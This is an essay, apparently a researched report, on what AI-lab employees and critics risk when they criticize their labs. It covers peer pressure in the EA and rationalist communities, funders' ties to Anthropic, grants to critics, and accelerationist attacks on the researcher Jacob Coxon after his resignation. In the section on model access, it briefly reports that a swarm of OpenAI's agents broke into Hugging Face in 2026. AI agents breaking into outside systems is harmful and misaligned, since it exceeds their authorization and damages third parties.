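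No one threatens or shuns him in the scenes he recounts. He kept quiet because he kept losing arguments. "I can't win any of the arguments," he recalls thinking in December, after a friend at the opera told him he was obviously unhappy. He concluded that he needed to work harder and find stronger evidence. He knew he liked his own grand theories too much, so he discounted his unease as a bias. When he told his manager he wasn't getting to work on projects he believed in, the manager suggested working more hours to fit them in.

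One night an Anthropic employee couldn't sleep because he was worried that the labs were training their models to behave like traumatized bureaucrats. He discussed this with a stranger on Twitter, and through him with a second stranger. Afterwards he considered reporting the second conversation to Anthropic's security team, though he couldn't remember sharing anything confidential. He wrote in his journal that he did not feel safe at the company, and resigned in April 2023, according to NDTV's *Why An Anthropic Employee Quit After Just Eight Months*. The day after he resigned, a friend said he was impressed.

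Vendrov's case shows how a group that settles things by argument can silence people without intending to. An employee who has only a strong feeling that something is wrong has, by the group's standards, nothing to contribute yet, and the colleagues she most admires are best able to rebut her half-formed objection. It would be a stretch to call this an informal sanction, since Vendrov never made his criticism public and nobody penalized him for it.

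He also describes a smaller kind of pressure. At lunch someone remarked that they were all there because they worried about AI destroying humanity, and a teammate replied that some of them just thought the technology was cool. After an awkward pause, the subject changed. A visitor to an Anthropic happy hour tells a similar story from a later period. He asked several employees why an early investor had believed the company would not push the frontier of AI capabilities. They agreed it was kind of weird, and the conversation moved on.

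In February 2023, while Vendrov was still at Anthropic, a visitor to Berkeley asked people in the EA community there what they found hard to say. The visitor formally interviewed fewer than ten people, most of whom worked on AI alignment to some extent, talked more casually with about 30, and published 23 short anonymous accounts from about ten of them. One man had friends at Anthropic and was uneasy about the company taking computing power from Google. He didn't tell them because they might doubt that he was on the same team, and because he might want a job there himself. Another had a friend at a lab whose work, he thought, could have effects ranging from insignificant to the end of civilization. He didn't say so because it would have been unbearably awkward and he feared for the friendship. A third, who had left an AI organization, toned down his opinion of its managers when people asked,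 because he expected to need another job in a small field.

The first two were protecting friends who worked at a lab. So a lab employee with doubts could know several people who share them and never find out, because each is too polite to criticize her employer. She would then think she is more alone than she is, and expect people to react worse to her criticism than they would.

Another interviewee, who wondered whether EA was doing harm, feared that his friends in the movement would stay only superficially involved with him if he left, and he had begun making friends outside it. His worry is understandable given how much work and social life can overlap. An AI safety researcher who spent several weeks at a time in Berkeley for work said that over a quarter of the guests at basically every social event came from the same office.

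Months later the interviewer asked everyone whether they still stood by their accounts. The answers suggest that fears about careers fade faster than fears about friends. Of six accounts of self-censorship in professional settings, the speakers had withdrawn two and softened three. Of five about social settings, they had softened only one and felt two more strongly than before, including the account of the friend whose work might end civilization. These numbers are tiny, and several accounts may come from the same person. The man with friends at Anthropic, whom the interviewer counted as a professional case, had become readier to speak to close friends but not to acquaintances. The interviewer also picked some accounts because they were surprising. The accounts show that such fears existed among people close to the labs in Berkeley in 2023, but not how common they were.

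### Signing and not signing

Signing a collective letter should be safer than writing alone if most colleagues support it, because nobody can shun everyone who signed. After OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, the staff threatened to leave en masse, and he returned with a new board (Fortune, 2024). Nearly all the employees signed the letter containing the threat, and there were reports of peer pressure to sign. The signers were criticizing the board, which was formally in charge, but their colleagues were on their side, and the few who didn't sign stood out.

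When 19 in 20 colleagues sign a letter, anyone who doesn't is conspicuous and has to explain why to the others. The near-unanimity is weak evidence of social pressure, because many who signed surely meant it, and most had shares whose value depended on how the crisis ended. But it does show how exposed a dissenter would have been that week.

The "right to warn" letter of June 2024 put its signers in a more typical position for critics, as a small minority criticizing the people in charge. According to TIME, they asked the labs to protect employees who raise concerns from reprisal, to let them raise concerns anonymously, and to accept a "culture of open criticism". Reprisal usually means action by an employer. Of the three requests, only anonymity would also hide a critic's identity from coworkers and housemates.

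Employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier", a July 2026 letter, had much less to fear because both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it. We can learn little from it about what employees lose when they voice criticism their employer doesn't want to hear.

### Standing in a community that likes to argue

In theory, the EA and rationalist communities should be good places for a critic, because their members admire people who change their minds and say unpopular things. An academic who blogs about EA's failings reports that EA groups keep inviting him to speak, that many of his readers are effective altruists, and that the EA community is more open to criticism than many others he belongs to. But he has a university job and doesn't need the community's approval.

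A researcher who has run organizations in EA wrote in 2023 that the people best placed to criticize mostly stay quiet, and that the loud critics have less to lose. He noted that anyone evaluating a longtermist organization (one concerned with the far future) would be judging people they meet at the same conferences. He asked whether a candid remark is worth perhaps a 3% chance of resentment, even when managers seem nice. He made up the figure, but his reasoning holds even if the chance is small, because the critic bears the whole risk while everyone shares the benefit of her candour.

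A software engineer who had moved to Berkeley to work on LessWrong was repeatedly surprised to hear that people were afraid to voice criticism. He thought they exaggerated the danger, and that they should speak up even if the danger was as great as they feared. He explained that this was easy for him to say because, if everyone in the field turned against him, he could get an ordinary programming job, and his friends and family in Los Angeles would be glad to have him back.

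One of his readers had also dismissed such fears as social anxiety. Then she applied for a job at a prominent longtermist organization, which rejected her immediately because she was not convinced of longtermism, as she had said in a published essay. She might have got an interview if she had kept her opinion to herself. She did not resent the organization, which had some reason to want staff who shared its outlook, but she no longer thought such fears were irrational.

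The best-documented recent test of how the community receives criticism of a lab involves an outside critic, Mikhail Samin. On 28 November 2025 he posted a long essay on LessWrong arguing that Anthropic's leaders had misled people and could not be trusted. He named individual executives and asked employees to consider either pressing for stronger governance or stopping work on more capable models. One reader called it one of the most persuasive and important articles ever posted there. People at Lighthaven congratulated him in person, although he had publicly criticized the group that runs it only weeks before.

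Others were hostile. A member of Anthropic's alignment team said he was tired of these threads. He agreed with some of the underlying facts but thought the framing was adversarial. He also said that two of Samin's claims about a California bill were false and that several of the sources were people he knew had lied about the company. His reaction fits the prediction that someone who believes in a lab's mission will take an attack on the lab badly. But he didn't seem to oppose criticism in general, since he mentioned that he had written down the circumstances in which he would quit in protest.

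The reply that most damaged Samin's standing came from a commenter who advised readers to treat the essay as a collection of links and ignore most of its interpretation. He based this partly on two earlier critiques by Samin that he considered careless. In a community that keeps track of people's records, each weak criticism makes it easier to dismiss the same person's next one.

This may well have been a judgement that the arguments were poor rather than a penalty for disloyalty. Samin himself described the earlier pieces as low-effort, and he removed a quotation from the new essay after readers pointed out that it was someone's recollection and not an employee's own words. When he asked for an example of a claim that went beyond his evidence, the commenter gave one about whether Anthropic was as focused on selling products as OpenAI. The commenter had also criticized Aschenbrenner's best-known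 essay, which he thought encouraged the race between the labs, for the same fault of arguing towards a fixed conclusion. He applied the same standard to both sides, so he was probably not just defending his own.

Some of what he wrote is harder to defend on those grounds. He asked whether Samin was quick to assume bad faith because he is Russian. Other readers objected to this, and it has no bearing on whether an executive broke a promise. He also disclosed that he was friends with people Samin had previously criticized and that about two-thirds of his wealth was in OpenAI shares. These ties don't make him wrong, but in a circle this small, almost anyone qualified to judge a critic will have similar ones.

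He also conceded that "by holding this standard I'm making criticism more costly". This is true even if every objection he raised was sound. Samin had to spend days defending details, his motives and his earlier work, and an Anthropic employee reading along would have seen that she could expect the same if she published something similar. One of the Berkeley interviewees said he never criticized other people's research because the debates would be long and tedious and would probably go nowhere. This community may put some people off criticism by taking critics very seriously, whereas other communities punish critics by ignoring them.

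A lab employee might be received better than Samin was, because she would have first-hand knowledge and readers tend to assume that an insider wants to improve the place. Coxon was received better, which fits this, but the two cases differ in too many ways to credit any single cause. Samin named people and wrote at length about past conduct that could be checked line by line, whereas Coxon named no one and wrote seven short posts, mostly about a danger that his colleagues already believed in. One commenter on Samin's essay thought that much of the quarrel came from different estimates of the danger, since a compromise that looks sensible if catastrophe is unlikely looks unforgivable if it is likely. People who disagree about that will judge each other harshly even if they aren't thinking about loyalty.

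### The people who left no record

Employees decide whether to speak partly by guessing what will happen to them, so those who speak differ from those who stay quiet. Suppose 100 employees have serious doubts about their lab. If they spoke out, 50 would keep their friends and 50 would lose most of them, and each has a fair idea which group they are in. Ten people in the first group go public, but only one in the second does. Someone who interviewed all 11 critics would find that one, or 9%, had lost most of their friends, even though 50% of the original 100 would have if they had all spoken out.

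If the frightened employees were wrong and hardly anyone would lose friends for criticizing their lab, the interviewer would also meet a handful of critics whose friendships had mostly survived. We can't tell from the cases of Coxon, Kokotajlo and Sharma which of the two situations is real.

Critics who do lose friends also have reasons not to write about it. A critic who describes being cut off by a friend also criticizes that friend in public, when she may still hope to reconcile. Time and distance make writing about it easier. Vendrov wrote his memoir when he worked at a company that makes image-generating AI and no longer needed Anthropic's good opinion. He says he wrote it partly in the hope that former colleagues and people at other labs would add their own.

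## Can criticism of a lab cost someone funding?

An employee who leaves a lab for a university or an ordinary tech company can earn a salary regardless of what the AI safety world thinks of her. If she wants to do independent safety research, campaign for regulation or start a non-profit, she will probably need a grant, unless she can live on her shares. Few funders make such grants, and the main ones have ties to Anthropic. The ties are well documented, but there is much less evidence that they make anyone hold back, and one of these funders has given generously to OpenAI's best-known critic.

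### Where the money comes from

Coefficient Giving is by far the largest of these funders. A recruitment post by its staff, *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, forecasts that Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, will give about $1 billion in AI grants in 2026. Coefficient Giving also advises dozens of other AI safety donors, some of whom have billions to give. Its program officers have wide discretion. *Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big*, a post on EA's main online forum, warns that one officer's uncertain judgement can virtually determine whether a grantee survives, though the writer thinks many of the officers are outstanding.

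Moskovitz bought shares in Anthropic in its first large funding round, in 2021. One critic says he did so on the advice of Holden Karnofsky, the husband of Anthropic's president. According to Longterm Wiki's *Dustin Moskovitz*, an unofficial compilation, Moskovitz and Tuna moved $500 million of their Anthropic shares into a non-profit vehicle in November 2025. If this unconfirmed report is right, the couple can't keep the gains on those shares, but they will still have more to give away if Anthropic does well.

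Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, denies that the organization belongs to one side. "We're definitely not the Anthropic Foundation," he told Smith (2026) in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*. Smith nonetheless calls the organization a favorite of Anthropic's executives and expects it to be one of the two main channels for the new AI fortunes.

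The Survival and Flourishing Fund is much smaller, and Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn pays for its grants. According to the fund's guide for 2026 applicants, an applicant first needs an advance, called a speculation grant, from people whom Tallinn or one of the fund's advisors has chosen. A panel of recommenders then estimates how much good each additional dollar would do at each organization. Tallinn similarly estimates the value of letting each recommender direct the next dollar. Software combines these estimates by simulating many ways of delegating the money, and Tallinn can adjust the results.

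The recommenders work in three groups, and an applicant's total is the sum of what each group would give, plus an amount based on the average of all of them. An applicant therefore needs a few enthusiastic recommenders rather than a majority. A hostile recommender can't easily block a critic whom others want to fund, although Tallinn could.

Some of the fund's rules would be awkward for someone who has just resigned. The fund doesn't support individuals unless an established charity agrees to receive the money for them, so a critic working alone first has to find a charity willing to be associated with her. The main deadline for 2026 was 22 April. Someone who resigned in September, as Jacob Coxon did, would have to wait for the next round, and a round takes six to eight months. She could receive a speculation grant sooner, usually within a month of approval. She could also apply to the new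 fund described in *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund*, which replaces the Long-Term Future Fund and promises fast, early grants to projects that might fail.

### Tallinn's explanation

Tallinn led Anthropic's $124 million funding round in May 2021, according to the newsletter amuse on X. People often ask him why he invests in AI if he fears it. He says his policy is, roughly, to invest in AI and spend the proceeds on AI safety, and he gives three reasons for it. First, prominent founders have no trouble raising money, so Anthropic would have found other investors. Second, the richer he is, the more he can give. Third, his giving matters most if AI advances quickly, which is presumably also when his shares would be worth most.

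He accepts that the criticism is fair. Before investing, he worried about seeming to approve of the company and talked it over with Eliezer Yudkowsky. But it isn't obvious to him that the world would be better if he had declined. Wei Dai, another longtime participant in the rationalist community, declined a chance to invest, partly because he thought owning shares would bias what he thought and said about Anthropic.

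Tallinn's explanation is a better answer to the charge that he helped a dangerous company than to the charge that he has a conflict of interest. His second reason describes that conflict. A critic who persuaded people that Anthropic was reckless might lower the value of its shares, and so reduce the money available to fund critics.

### Donors with Anthropic shares

The third source of money is Anthropic's staff. The company's seven co-founders have pledged to donate 80% of their wealth. In early 2026, when Anthropic was worth $380 billion, Transformer put the pledges at $37.8 billion. Fortune (2026) reported that the valuation had reached $965 billion by June, which would make the pledges worth about $96 billion if the co-founders' shareholdings had not changed. Other employees were able to sell shares for the first time in February 2026, in a $6 billion offer.

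Most of these donors haven't decided where to give yet, so nobody can describe how they choose. Some will let Coefficient Giving or another advisory group, such as Longview Philanthropy, choose for them. Berger told Smith that he had "basically no idea" how much money would come to him, because the donors are individuals.

A critic of Anthropic who sought money from these donors would be asking them to fund criticism of the company whose shares make up most of their wealth. A forum commenter quoted by Transformer predicted that they would be "hesitant to bite the hand that feeds them". Employees can also be tempted to keep quiet, since someone who has pledged millions in shares to charity could reason that speaking out would hurt the charities. One Anthropic employee wrote down the circumstances in which he would quit, and resolved not to count his pay or his pledged donations as a reason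 to stay or keep quiet, presumably because he thought they might otherwise sway him.

Some of the organizations likely to receive this money have rules about accepting it. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, told Transformer that it refuses money from AI companies, their executives, and people it works with directly on major risk decisions. Epoch AI, which tracks progress in AI, accepts money from large labs. The Center for AI Safety and FAR AI had no published policy on donations from lab employees.

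### Do these ties make people hold back?

*EA as a Moloch nobody chose*, another forum post, discusses what will happen when an AI company's workforce becomes the main source of funding for the groups meant to oversee the company. ("Moloch" is the blogger Scott Alexander's name for a competitive trap that nobody in it wants.) The writer compares this to a drug company funding the institute that evaluates its drugs. Even if the drugs work and the researchers are honest, the institute becomes less able to report that a drug doesn't work, and nobody notices this problem until a drug fails.

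The argument, applied to critics of the labs, is that applicants hold back criticism because they know that funding is concentrated and that the funders have an interest in the labs.

There is good evidence that AI safety funding is concentrated. Coefficient Giving acknowledges that it and Good Ventures provide a large share of the field's philanthropic funding, and invites others to correct its blind spots. Tallinn's fund recommended $34.33 million in its 2025 round, about 86% of it for AI, according to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*. Coefficient Giving's forecast for 2026 is more than 30 times that, although the gap between the two donors is smaller than this suggests, because about half of Tallinn's philanthropy goes through other channels. Counting funders also makes the field look more varied than it is. *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a digest for people seeking grants, warns that the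 same money can appear in more than one row because some of the funders it lists give to others.

Concentrated funding can also make losing a small donor expensive. Many of Coefficient Giving's top grantees want only a minority of their money to come from any one source. Suppose a group with a budget of $1 million gets half of it from Good Ventures and won't go above half. If other donors withdraw $200,000 because they dislike something the group published, they still give $300,000, so the group can accept only $300,000 from Good Ventures. Its budget falls by $400,000, even though Good Ventures didn't object to the publication.

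The funders also have a documented interest in Anthropic, at least in that they own shares in it or have close relatives there. The Next Web argues that independent scrutiny of the labs is coming to depend on the labs' own valuations. Any effect on particular grants is an inference. An investor who thinks AI could kill everyone has reasons to pay for criticism, even of a company he partly owns. Tallinn also leaves most of the assessment of grants to recommenders, who may own no shares in it.

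Applicants think about what funders want. The forum post *Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big* gives a first-hand account of strategy meetings where people asked, "what will Coefficient Giving think of that?" But grantees in every field ask this about their funders, and the post doesn't connect the question with criticism of labs. In 2025, a student deciding on a career in AI safety wondered on the same forum whether Open Philanthropy's money and its links to Anthropic were pushing the field towards research and away from campaigning against the labs, though he called this "just a suspicion".

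The last step in the argument, that applicants hold back criticism, rests almost entirely on inference. None of these writers names a group that softened its criticism of a lab to please a funder. It has probably happened at least once, given how people behave around money. But self-censorship is hard to distinguish from sincere agreement, because funders choose grantees who share their outlook. A group that thinks Anthropic is the least bad lab may get money from people who think the same, without either side withholding criticism.

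### Access to models

Safety groups may also criticize a lab less because they need its models. Researchers often can't study how a large model works, or test it before release, without access that only the lab can give. Brangus, a blogger who knows many people in AI safety, writes in *Anthropic Is Not Your Friend* that many of them deliberately criticize the labs less in public to stay on good terms, and that many have told him so. He thinks this applies to Anthropic in particular.

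His account is second-hand and he names nobody, but he is reporting what people told him about their own behaviour, so it is more direct evidence of holding back than anything above about grants.

A lab no longer pays its former employee, but it may still control access to models that her new employer needs. If she joins a group that tests models and then publishes a harsh essay about the lab, her new colleagues could lose that access. A director who foresees this might ask her to tone the essay down, or hire someone less outspoken, even if the lab has given no warning.

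Labs have a reason not to cut off critics, however, because a clean report from a tester that never finds fault is worth little to them. After a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke into the developer site Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI brought in METR and Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, to analyze the incident. Redwood had received $36 million from Coefficient Giving the previous November, so its survival hardly depended on OpenAI's goodwill, but it still needed OpenAI's cooperation to see the evidence. A small group without a large grant or a reputation would find it harder to risk a quarrel with a lab.

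Brangus also warns against treating silence as approval. He has heard people in EA assume that anyone who doesn't criticize an organization must admire it. If safety groups keep quiet to protect their access, an employee with doubts may wrongly conclude that the experts think her lab is doing fine.

### Grants to critics

The AI Futures Project, which Daniel Kokotajlo now leads, is the main counterexample to the claim that funders punish critics. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) lists $505,000 for the project, and the fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists $2,035,000, the largest amount for any organization on that year's list.

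The $2,035,000 includes a $500,000 matching pledge, which Tallinn pays only if other donors contribute. Amuse on X used these grants to question the independence of people who promoted Coxon's posts. It counts two entries for the project in 2025, but the fund's list has one.

Several other organizations on the two lists criticize or monitor labs, or help people who do.

| Organization | 2024 | 2025 | Matching pledge within the 2025 sum |
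|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | $505,000 | $2,035,000 | $500,000 |
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants to halt the race to superintelligence | $54,000 | $1,607,000 | $1,392,000 |
| AI Lab Watch, which graded labs on safety | not listed | $371,000 | none |
| OAISIS, which supports people at AI companies who want to raise concerns | not listed | $251,000 | none |
| The Midas Project, an industry watchdog | $31,000 | not listed | not applicable |

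Tallinn's fund also grew overall, from $19.01 million in recommendations to $34.33 million. But the AI Futures Project's share more than doubled, from 2.7% to 5.9%, while Kokotajlo was becoming better known as a critic. This suggests the fund was not trying to discourage people from attacking OpenAI.

Most of MIRI's money was conditional on outside donations. Applicants could choose to take some or all of their money as a matching pledge, and those who did got a boost in the evaluation, so the condition doesn't mean Tallinn's support for MIRI was weak. But a critic's organization that chooses a matching pledge gets that money only if other donors give too.

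Being part of a small community can also help a critic who applies for money. Scott Alexander, a recommender for the fund in 2024, later co-wrote *AI 2027* with Kokotajlo. His group supported only $71,000 of that year's grant, so there is no sign that he swayed the decision. Most of the grant, $352,000, came from a group that looks for projects to prevent concentrations of power. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz was one of that group's recommenders.

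However, Kokotajlo is only one grantee, and an exceptional one. The safety community already admired him for refusing to sign OpenAI's non-disparagement agreement before most of the money arrived, and *AI 2027* reached a very wide audience. A less famous critic with an ordinary research proposal can't assume that Tallinn's recommenders would be as enthusiastic. The grants also aren't evidence of how Coefficient Giving, which has most of the money available to a critic, would respond.

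### OpenAI's critics and Anthropic's critics

The relevant known shareholdings of Tallinn and Moskovitz are in Anthropic, while Kokotajlo became known for criticizing OpenAI. The grants to the AI Futures Project are therefore a poor test of how an Anthropic investor treats Anthropic's critics. *AI 2027* warns about the whole race, so it seems unfair to conclude, as a cynic could, that Tallinn was paying someone to attack a competitor.

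MIRI and AI Lab Watch are better tests. MIRI believes that no company should be building superintelligence, and AI Lab Watch graded Anthropic along with its competitors. Tallinn's fund supported both, so at least one major Anthropic investor is willing to pay for work that finds fault with Anthropic. But neither is a former employee with inside knowledge, and a funder can more easily forgive an old opponent's general objection than an insider's detailed account of broken promises.

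Transformer predicts that donors who got rich at Anthropic will favor work that makes the company look responsible, such as evaluations and practical rules for governing AI, and will give little to MIRI or to campaigners like PauseAI. The reason needn't be self-interest. People who chose to work at Anthropic mostly believe that powerful AI can be built safely, so they would probably think a campaign to stop it was a waste of money even if they owned no shares.

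A former OpenAI employee should therefore find it easier to get funding than a former Anthropic employee with the same complaint and an equally good proposal. The OpenAI critic can approach funders who own shares in a competitor and donors whose colleagues left OpenAI over similar worries, while the Anthropic critic has to approach people who have invested in the company she is criticizing or have family there. No two real applicants are similar enough to confirm this. Coxon worked at both labs and criticized both, so if he ever applies for a grant, it will be hard to attribute the outcome to what he wrote about either one.

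### Has any funder refused a critic?

The fund's grant lists and the reporting by Transformer and Semafor contain no case of a funder refusing or withdrawing a grant because the applicant had criticized a lab. There may be unreported cases. The closest example is an accusation against Coefficient Giving by Holly Elmore of PauseAI US, but she is an outside critic and her claim is unproven.

A refusal of this kind would be hard to detect. Tallinn's fund publishes the names of organizations it supports but not those it turns down, and it promises applicants to keep its evaluations private. Three of its twelve recommenders in 2025 were anonymous. The Midas Project is on the 2024 list but not the 2025 list, which is incomplete. Its absence could mean that someone took offence at its campaigns, but it could equally mean that it didn't apply, that it found money elsewhere, or that the recommenders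 preferred other projects.

Funders also drop whole categories of work for strategic reasons, and a critic's work may happen to fall in one of them. An officer annoyed with an applicant can reduce a grant instead of refusing it, or take so long that the applicant gives up. The applicant may suspect the reason but keep quiet because she hopes to apply again next year. And someone who expects a refusal may never apply, which leaves no decision to investigate.

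Even full access to a funder's files might not show whether it penalizes critics. Suppose a funder accepts 30% of ordinary applicants but only 20% of equally good applicants who have criticized a lab. That is a severe penalty, which cuts a critic's chances by a third. On average, 4 of 20 critics would succeed, compared with 6 if there were no penalty. But an unbiased funder would accept 4 or fewer of the 20 about 24% of the time by chance. To have an 80% chance of detecting the penalty by the usual statistical standard, a researcher would need about 290 critics and 290 similar applicants who had never criticized a lab. Probably fewer than 290 lab employees have ever criticized their employers publicly and then applied for a grant.

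## How do pro-industry and accelerationist communities attack critics?

Accelerationists and other supporters of the AI industry usually have no friendship or funding to withdraw from a critic, so they attack her credibility in public. The fullest record of these attacks comes from Jacob Coxon's resignation in September 2026, though hostility to insider critics began several years earlier.

### Before Coxon

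Timnit Gebru co-led Google's Ethical AI team until December 2020, when she left after a dispute over a paper on the risks of large language models. She says Google fired her, and Google says she resigned. The Verge reported three months later that strangers, some using anonymous accounts, had been harassing her and her defenders online. Attacks on a critic's defenders can harm her more than attacks on her, because they discourage people from supporting her. Gebru's work concerned bias and the costs of large models rather than extinction, and nobody yet used the label e/acc, so this kind of hostility doesn't depend on the dispute over whether AI will kill everyone.

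Effective accelerationism began among a few pseudonymous Twitter accounts in 2022. Its supporters call their opponents "decels", short for decelerationists, and the rhyme with "incel" is probably part of the appeal. In October 2023 the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen published a manifesto with a similar outlook, in which he wrote that a death is "a form of murder" if someone stopped the AI that could have prevented it from existing. People who take this literally will find it hard to see a safety researcher as someone whose estimates merely differ from theirs.

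A month later OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman. Two of the directors who voted him out, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, had ties to effective altruism (EA), and many people in tech blamed the movement for nearly destroying a thriving company. Vinod Khosla, an early investor in OpenAI, wrote of the directors' "religion of 'effective altruism'". The board said only that Altman had not been consistently candid with it, and Emmett Shear, who ran OpenAI for a few days, denied that the board had removed Altman over a specific disagreement about safety. People continued to blame EA anyway, and by 2026 a commentator could hold a tie to EA against a critic without explaining what was wrong with it.

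### The first fifteen minutes

Coxon posted his resignation thread on X on 8 September. The next day Parker Thayer, a researcher at the Capital Research Center, a conservative group that investigates non-profits and their donors, called the thread "the start of a VERY sophisticated and well-funded PR operation". He wrote that the operation's purpose was to help Democrats regulate AI into oblivion. His case, as summarized in *Welcome to the AI doom wars* (Ough, 2026), rests largely on who shared the thread first.

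Three people who work on AI risk for advocacy or research groups shared it with their own comments within 15 minutes: Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network and Daniel Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI researcher. The 14th person to do so, about 27 minutes in, worked on AI safety at Coefficient Giving, according to amuse on X. The posts are public, so anyone can check the times.

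Coxon's own account makes it likely that some people knew his plans in advance. He told Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic* that he decided to leave on his own and then sought advice from friends and members of the AI safety community. According to the profile, those people quickly amplified what he wrote. This is coordination in a weak sense, and most people would tell a few friends before doing something frightening. It isn't evidence that anyone wrote the thread for him, paid him, or chose the date to suit a political party.

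Thayer did find the date suspicious, because Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had announced a bill to ban artificial superintelligence five days before the thread. But Sanders would have cited a viral warning no matter who had arranged it, and even David Sacks, Coxon's most prominent accuser, said he didn't think the senator had planned any of this.

The network of early sharers can't explain the size of the audience either. The same circles presumably wanted Jan Leike's and Mrinank Sharma's resignations to spread, yet those posts reached far fewer people. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, gives more weight to the public mood. Opinion trackers found that majorities turned against data centers in February and March 2026, and by September 64% of people in a Reuters/Ipsos poll thought it wasn't good to build them rapidly. He also notes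 that something as arbitrary as which accounts share a post first can start a mass shift in opinion. Thayer may therefore be right that the first 15 minutes mattered, even if his explanation for them is wrong.

Elon Musk replied to Thayer on X that he thought "the groundwork for this psy op (for lack of a better term)" had been laid long ago and that Coxon's thread had only set it off. A psy op, or psychological operation, is a military term for covertly manipulating what people believe. Ough links to the post, so Musk almost certainly made the remark, but the words Ough quotes offer no evidence of an operation. Musk owns a competing lab, and he was soon calling for slower development too, along with Altman and Dario Amodei, according to Asianet Newsable's *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Who Warned AI Could 'Kill Us All'*. He seems to have distrusted the people behind the warning more than the warning.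 Coxon had already written in the thread that the fear inside the labs was "not a marketing stunt". This answers the suspicion in general terms, but he would have said it whether or not the suspicion was correct.

### Sacks on All-In

Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, co-hosts All-In, a podcast about technology and politics. The LessWrong post *in which i make the mistake of fully covering an episode of* All-In rebuts the hosts' earlier attack on people who worry about AI, but credits the hosts with repeatedly agreeing that the risk to humanity's existence is real.

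The discussion of Coxon is available in an unofficial French translation, Ciel voilé's *Coxon, lanceur d'alerte de l'IA ?*, which doesn't mark who is speaking. The hosts argue that Coxon offered only vague impressions, with no data, reports or leaks. They find it odd that an account with almost no followers reached so many people in a day. They point out that Jaan Tallinn funds the groups that shared the thread first and also led Anthropic's first large funding round. They ask why Anthropic didn't disavow Coxon, as they think a healthy company would have done.

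Tallinn's fund does support Encode AI and Kokotajlo's group. For Wildeford's group, amuse on X cites a grant to the AI Policy Institute, an organization with a slightly different name, and doesn't explain how the two are connected.

The hosts' best evidence is that the Wall Street Journal published its exclusive on the resignation at 7:46 p.m., 18 minutes before Coxon announced it. They conclude that the newspaper had the story under embargo, meaning that someone gave a reporter the news early on condition that it stay secret until an agreed time. If the timestamps are right, the Journal must have known beforehand. But Coxon is the most obvious person to have told the paper, and people who want the public to notice a resignation often speak to a reporter first. Sacks wanted to ask who had put a fairly junior researcher in touch with the Journal, but Coxon, who had asked to come on the show,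 cancelled that morning. One host guessed that he feared a tough interview.

Sacks went further and suggested that Coxon might have joined Anthropic already planning to leave in this way. Amuse on X, which otherwise sides with Sacks, concedes that there is no proof of this. Coxon says he chose Anthropic because it had a better reputation for safety than its rivals. A week before he resigned, he moved from training models to research on making them safer, but he still had a "feeling of impending doom", according to Free Press Journal's *Meet Jacob Coxon* (2026).

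Accounts from people who knew him make it seem unlikely that he was an infiltrator. Will DePue, a former colleague at OpenAI, called him a "normal researcher" with the usual concerns. A friend once tried to persuade him to leave pretraining because it could be dangerous for the world, but he stayed. A determined activist might do the same for cover, but if we accept that explanation, no behaviour could count as evidence against the theory.

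### Six weeks or four months

Several attackers said that Coxon had worked at Anthropic only very briefly. Townhall (2026), a conservative site, wrote that the job had lasted less than two months "by most accounts" and reproduced a post by the commentator Jordan Schachtel making the same claim. As part of his proof, Schachtel cited a photograph of Coxon that he had traced to a machine-learning conference on 8 July. He also withdrew an earlier correction in which he had apparently conceded that the job had lasted longer.

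According to Coxon's interview with Axios, relayed in Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested*, he left Anthropic after four months, two months short of the six that staff must complete before any shares vest. If Schachtel is right, Coxon was at least four months short. A photograph is weak evidence of when a job began, since even a conference badge may show the employer someone had on the day they registered. A contract or a statement from Anthropic would be much better evidence, but none of these accounts cites one.

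The answer matters less than the effort people put into it suggests. Coxon's warning was about both labs and drew on three years of work, most of it at OpenAI. He also told Axios that he had not personally seen Anthropic compromise on safety, so he wasn't claiming a discovery there that a longer stay would have made more credible. But he made the vesting date part of his story, and if the four months turned out to be wrong, people could reasonably trust him less about other things that only he can confirm.

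### The scholarship

Several attackers also accuse Coxon of receiving about $20,000 in 2022 from a scholarship program run by Good Ventures, Dustin Moskovitz's foundation. Coxon had not yet worked at a lab at that time.

 

The attackers consider the award significant because Moskovitz had bought shares in Anthropic a year earlier. The figure of $20,159 comes from the Capital Research Center's reading of the foundation's filings. Goertzel (2026), in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, repeats it but admits that the records naming individual recipients no longer seem to be public. The program certainly existed, but the claim that Coxon was one of its scholars rests for now on the word of an organization that was campaigning against him. Neither Goertzel nor Townhall quotes any answer from him.

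Even if the claim is true, a student award from four years earlier gives Good Ventures no leverage over him. He went on to spend three years making AI models more capable, which a funder worried about extinction is unlikely to have wanted. The award would show that he moved in or near EA circles before he joined OpenAI, but he seems to make little effort to hide this. He told Hindustan Times that he read Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* at school and that it helped convince him that AI could threaten humanity's existence.

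### The PR firm

The most damaging claim came later, when Pirate Wires, a publication about technology and politics, reported that a communications firm called DEY. Ideas + Influence had worked with Coxon on media appearances. According to Asianet Newsable's summary of the investigation, Pirate Wires spoke to two people familiar with the matter and saw an email in which the firm tried to book Coxon for an interview on 9 September.

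That same day, Bret Baier of Fox News had asked Coxon whether he had worked with "any third parties" on his "whistleblowing and coming out". Coxon answered, "Not at all."

If Pirate Wires has the facts right, that answer was incomplete at best. Coxon may have thought Baier was asking only about his decision and the thread, and the firm may have started helping only once hundreds of reporters wanted to talk to him. But Coxon later said he had also sought advice from AI safety people before he posted, which a viewer would not have guessed from "not at all." Neither Coxon nor the firm immediately responded to Pirate Wires. We would need to know when he hired the firm, or who hired it for him, to tell whether he misled Baier or answered a narrower question.

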